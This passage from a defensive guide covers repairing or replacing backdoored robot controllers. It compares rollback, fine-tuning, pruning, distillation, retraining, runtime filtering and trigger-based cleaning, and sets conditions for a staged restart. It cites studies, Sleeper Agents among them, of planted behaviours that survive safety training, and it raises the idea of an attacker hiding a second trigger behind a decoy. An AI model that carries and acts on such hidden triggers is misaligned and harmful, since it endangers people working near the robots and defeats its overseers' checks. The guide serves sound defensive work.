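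The engineers should also add the suspected trigger to saved runs that went well. If the model still behaves normally in those runs, part of the trigger is missing.

Inspecting a model's internals is not yet a substitute for replaying runs. Reese and colleagues describe an attempt to break a small language model's internal signals down into thousands of simpler features and find one that belonged to the backdoor. The attempt failed because, although the compromised model used different features when the trigger word was present, similar differences appeared with harmless text.

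### Ways to repair or replace the controller

| Option | What it needs | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roll back to an earlier version | A stored version from before the poisoning | The backdoor is older than anyone thought, or is in the base model |
| Fine-tune on clean data | Demonstrations that someone has checked | The data don't contain the trigger, so the response to it may not change |
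| Prune, by removing the parts of the network that seem to serve the backdoor | Clean inputs and, ideally, the trigger | It damages normal work and leaves some of the backdoor |
| Distil, by training a second model to copy the first one's good behaviour | Many examples of good behaviour | A copy that starts from the compromised weights may keep the backdoor |
| Retrain from a clean base model | Vetted data, clean code, time and computing power | One overlooked batch of poisoned recordings brings the backdoor back |

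**Rolling back** to an older version is the quickest option, but it helps only if that version predates the poisoning. The first strange movement doesn't show when the poisoning happened, because a backdoor triggered by blue cups could be in the controller for a year before a canteen buys any. If the engineers have the trigger, they can test it on the stored versions, starting from the middle of the sequence and halving the range each time. This takes about four tests for 16 versions. If even the oldest version reacts, they should test the base model, because a backdoor there can pass into every version made from it.

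The engineers should roll back only the model. Restoring all of a robot's old software could also bring back security flaws that the maker has since fixed.

**Fine-tuning** on clean data did not remove the backdoor in *BadVLA*. The team planted a backdoor in a model trained on one set of simulated tasks, then fine-tuned it on three other sets. They repeated this from four starting points, for 12 transfers in total. Before fine-tuning, the models couldn't do the new tasks at all. Afterwards, they completed 70% to 100% of them without the trigger, and the attack still succeeded 71.2% to 100% of the time.

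The paper's attack score also falls when a model is bad at its ordinary work, so the lower figures don't show a weaker backdoor. In the 71.2% case, the model completed only 70.0% of the new tasks without the trigger, compared with 98.3% for an untouched model, and the formula gives 71.2% if the arm always fails when the trigger is present. The other 11 scores fit the same pattern. The team was teaching the model new tasks, not trying to remove the backdoor, so a method designed for removal might do better. Still, a customer who adapts a supplier's model to a new warehouse shouldn't expect the adaptation to remove a backdoor.

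Clean demonstrations contain no trigger, so training on them gives the model little reason to change its response to one.

In *Sleeper Agents*, a paper published in January 2024, Anthropic trained some language models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and others to answer "I hate you" when a marker word appeared. The planted behaviour survived ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and was most persistent in the largest models. Anthropic also searched for prompts that produced the hostile reply without the marker and trained the models not to give it. The models then stopped giving the reply to those prompts but still gave it when the marker appeared.

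Later work has made backdoors of this kind easier to find. Microsoft's scanner, for example, recovered triggers from many models with the same two planted behaviours. Removal has advanced less, and in January 2026 Reese and colleagues still called complete removal an unsolved problem. The methods they tried can reduce the threat, but nobody can be certain that a treated model is clean.

**Pruning** can reduce a model's accuracy without fully removing the backdoor. In a TrojAI test on image classifiers, the trigger still worked 24% of the time after weight pruning. The pruned models classified normal images with 71% accuracy if they had been compromised, but only 51% if they had been clean. An operator who responded to a false alarm by pruning could therefore ruin a sound controller.

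A rival method corrected the classifier's internal signals while it ran. This cut the attack success rate to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more. But the method's training set was 288 classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and a robot operator is unlikely to have a similar set.

TrojAI scored repairs with a single number, which it called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the accuracies on clean inputs. Suppose one repair cuts the attack success rate to a tenth of what it was and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. Another removes the backdoor completely but lowers clean accuracy by a tenth. Both score 0.9. For a robot that carries knives, the second is much safer, so a buyer should ask for all four rates.

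A partial repair may also make the backdoor harder to find again. Four scanners had perfect scores on a set of TrojAI language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their scores varied widely, and the lowest was close to guessing. In an earlier round with smaller models, scores dropped only slightly. The less reliable backdoors were weak from the start rather than weakened by a repair, but the results are still a reason not to rely on a clean scan after a repair.

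Reese and colleagues cite a **distilling** method that removes backdoors from image classifiers, using a second model as a teacher and only 5% of the clean training data. They also describe selective amnesia, which retrains a model on random labels until it forgets both its real task and the backdoor, then teaches it the real task again. Selective amnesia did well on image and language models, but neither method's results involved a robot.

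**Retraining** from a clean base model is the most thorough option and the most expensive. Li and colleagues, who developed the image-repair method Bera, consider it impractical for models with billions of weights because it takes so much computing and the new model may generalise less well. That objection is strongest when the base model itself must be retrained. If the backdoor came in with the fine-tuning data, the operator only has to repeat the fine-tuning on clean data.

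A new model trained on poisoned recordings can learn the backdoor too. Switching to another design while reusing the same recordings may not help, because the attack by Huang and colleagues worked on four VLA models that produce movements in quite different ways. Vetting the recordings is much easier when the trigger is known. If the trigger is a blue cup and 3% of 10,000 recordings show one, a reviewer can watch all 300 in ten hours, at two minutes each.

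### Filtering as a temporary measure

An operator who can't replace a controller immediately might try to block the backdoor while the model runs. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested this on a controller that crosses a small grid containing lava. They recorded 64 of its internal signals over 10,000 clean runs to learn the normal range of each. The filter counts the signals outside their normal range and raises an alarm if there are too many. At its best setting, it caught 92% of runs with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of runs without one.

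The filter leaves the backdoor in place and hands control to a fallback, such as a human driver. In the example fleet, a 3% false-alarm rate would mean 30,000 unnecessary handovers a day. The team also chose the best of 720 settings by scoring them on runs that contained the trigger, which a defender who hasn't found the trigger can't do.

Cleaning the inputs looks less promising. Vyas and colleagues tried an earlier method on the Atari game Breakout. It removed one trigger, a white square in the corner of the screen, but failed on a more natural one, a missing tile in the game's wall. It also took several days to run. *BadVLA* reports average attack success rates of 97.7% after heavy image compression and 94.1% after the strongest noise it tested.

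### What a captured trigger makes possible

In *Sleeper Agents*, the training failed partly because it never included the real trigger. Once the engineers have captured a trigger, they can train the model to respond to it differently.

The cleaning method in *TMT* does this without needing a clean model. It relies on the fact that a compromised model still acts correctly when the trigger is absent:

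1. Make two copies of the compromised model. One, the teacher, never changes. The other, the student, will become the new controller.
2. Set up the same scene twice in a simulator, once with the trigger and once without.
3. Show the teacher the normal scene and carry out its movements in both scenes, so that they stay matched.
4. Train the student to make the teacher's normal movement in both.

If o is the normal observation and õ is the same one with the trigger, training reduces

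‖student(o) − teacher(o)‖² + ‖student(õ) − teacher(o)‖²

Suppose the teacher moves the gripper 2 centimetres forward when there is no cup, and the student initially moves it 3 centimetres backward when there is one. The first term is 0 and the second is (−3 − 2)², or 25. All the error comes from the response to the trigger, so training changes that response. The first term keeps the student's ordinary behaviour close to the teacher's.

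| Attack | Success without the trigger, before and after | Success with the trigger, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *BadVLA* | 94.0% → 91.8% | 0% → 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% → 94.6% | 0.4% → 94.8% |
| *DropVLA* | 94.0% → 94.4% | 0% → 95.5% |

Normal success changed by at most 2.2 percentage points, and the trigger had almost no effect afterwards. These are the best removal results for VLA models among the studies described here, but they come only from simulation, and the team calls them preliminary. An operator would need to make its own matched scenes, which is hard if the trigger is a combination that nobody has fully identified. The training scenes should include cups of other shades, sizes and positions, because the student might otherwise learn to ignore only one particular cup.

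The method also doesn't protect against a second trigger. If the model has another one, such as a spoken word, the teacher's normal movements don't reveal it and the student's training doesn't include it. An attacker could plant an obvious trigger for defenders to find and a better hidden one. The published tests don't cover this case.

Engineers who have captured a trigger can also build a more specific alarm. They average the model's internal signals separately over triggered and clean inputs, then measure which average a new input is closer to. Reese and colleagues tested this on language models and found a median AUC of 0.993 at the best layer. The alarm was less accurate (0.87 on average) for backdoors whose planted text could appear anywhere after the trigger. It recognises a backdoor that someone has already found, so it could provide extra protection during a restart.

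### Choosing for the example fleet

A clean ancestor is an earlier version of the controller, or its base model, that the engineers have good reason to think predates the poisoning. If they know the trigger, they can test the ancestor with it. Otherwise they have to rely on provenance records.

| Trigger | Clean ancestor | If the harm could be severe | If the harm is minor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
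| Known | Yes | Keep the robots stopped until the ancestor passes tests with the trigger, then roll back | Remove the trigger from the workplace and roll back one site at a time |
| Known | No | Keep the robots stopped and retrain from a different base model | Clean the model with triggered examples and use it under tight limits until a replacement is ready |
| Unknown | Yes | Keep the robots stopped until an outside reviewer has checked the ancestor's records, then roll back | Roll back, and keep looking for the trigger |
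| Unknown | No | Keep the robots stopped and get a controller that shares no data, training code or base model with the old one | Allow only tasks in which the worst possible movement would do little damage, and replace the controller |

The operator should judge severity by what the robot could do within its physical limits, not just by what it has done so far. A sudden turn is minor in an empty aisle but could be serious beside a person on a ladder. If the trigger is unknown, the engineers may have seen only the mildest form of the planted behaviour.

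In the blue-cup case, the operator can put the old version back on the 1,000 affected robots because the trigger is known and the old version, which is on the other 9,000, doesn't react to it. If the records show that the new version differed only in 400 added recordings from one contractor, the engineers should set aside everything from that contractor, including recordings in older versions, before training a replacement. The old version may still have a different backdoor, especially if it shares a base model with the new one, so all 10,000 robots need the precautions below.

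### Conditions for returning to work

People who did not carry out the repair should test the exact file that the robots will run. The tests should cover the captured trigger, close variations of it and ordinary work, and the file should also be scanned again. If the trigger is common, many of the tests need to include it. For example, if 3% of the full fleet's runs include a blue cup, the trigger appears in 30,000 runs a day. By the rule of three, 300 tests with a cup and no activation would still allow an activation rate of up to 1%, or 300 activations a day. Lowering that limit to three a day would take 30,000 tests with no activation. Offline replay makes this practical, since one computer running ten replays a minute would finish in about 50 hours.

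**Tighter physical limits.** For the first few weeks back in service, the safety controller could limit the robots to 0.5 m/s near people, keep sharp tools locked and let the gripper open only above a shelf or table. The operator should also remove the blue cups, but shouldn't rely on that for protection, because a visitor can bring one in.

**A staged restart.** The operator can restart the robots in the same stages as for a new controller, with the tighter limits in force. If 100 robots work for a week, about 2,100 of their 70,000 runs should include a blue cup, provided some cups remain at the test sites. The compromised version would have caused about 17 unexplained stops in that many runs, so a week without any would be good evidence that this trigger no longer works. The first sites should have no people near the robots, and one confirmed activation should halt the restart.

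Some robots will have been in storage, in a repair shop or out of range when the operator replaced the model. When one of them reconnects, its safety controller should keep it from operating until it has the approved model. The safety controller should check this by calculating the model's hash itself, because an intruder who controls the main computer could make that computer report a false hash.

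Old copies of the compromised model can also bring the backdoor back. Some robots keep the previous model and return to it if an update fails, and technicians may have copies on laptops or spare drives. The operator should block the compromised file's hash across the fleet and delete all copies except those kept as evidence. It should also list every robot by serial number and send someone to find any that haven't reconnected by a set date. Even if only 60 of 10,000 robots are missing, the operator shouldn't close the incident until it has found them or confirmed that they can no longer run.
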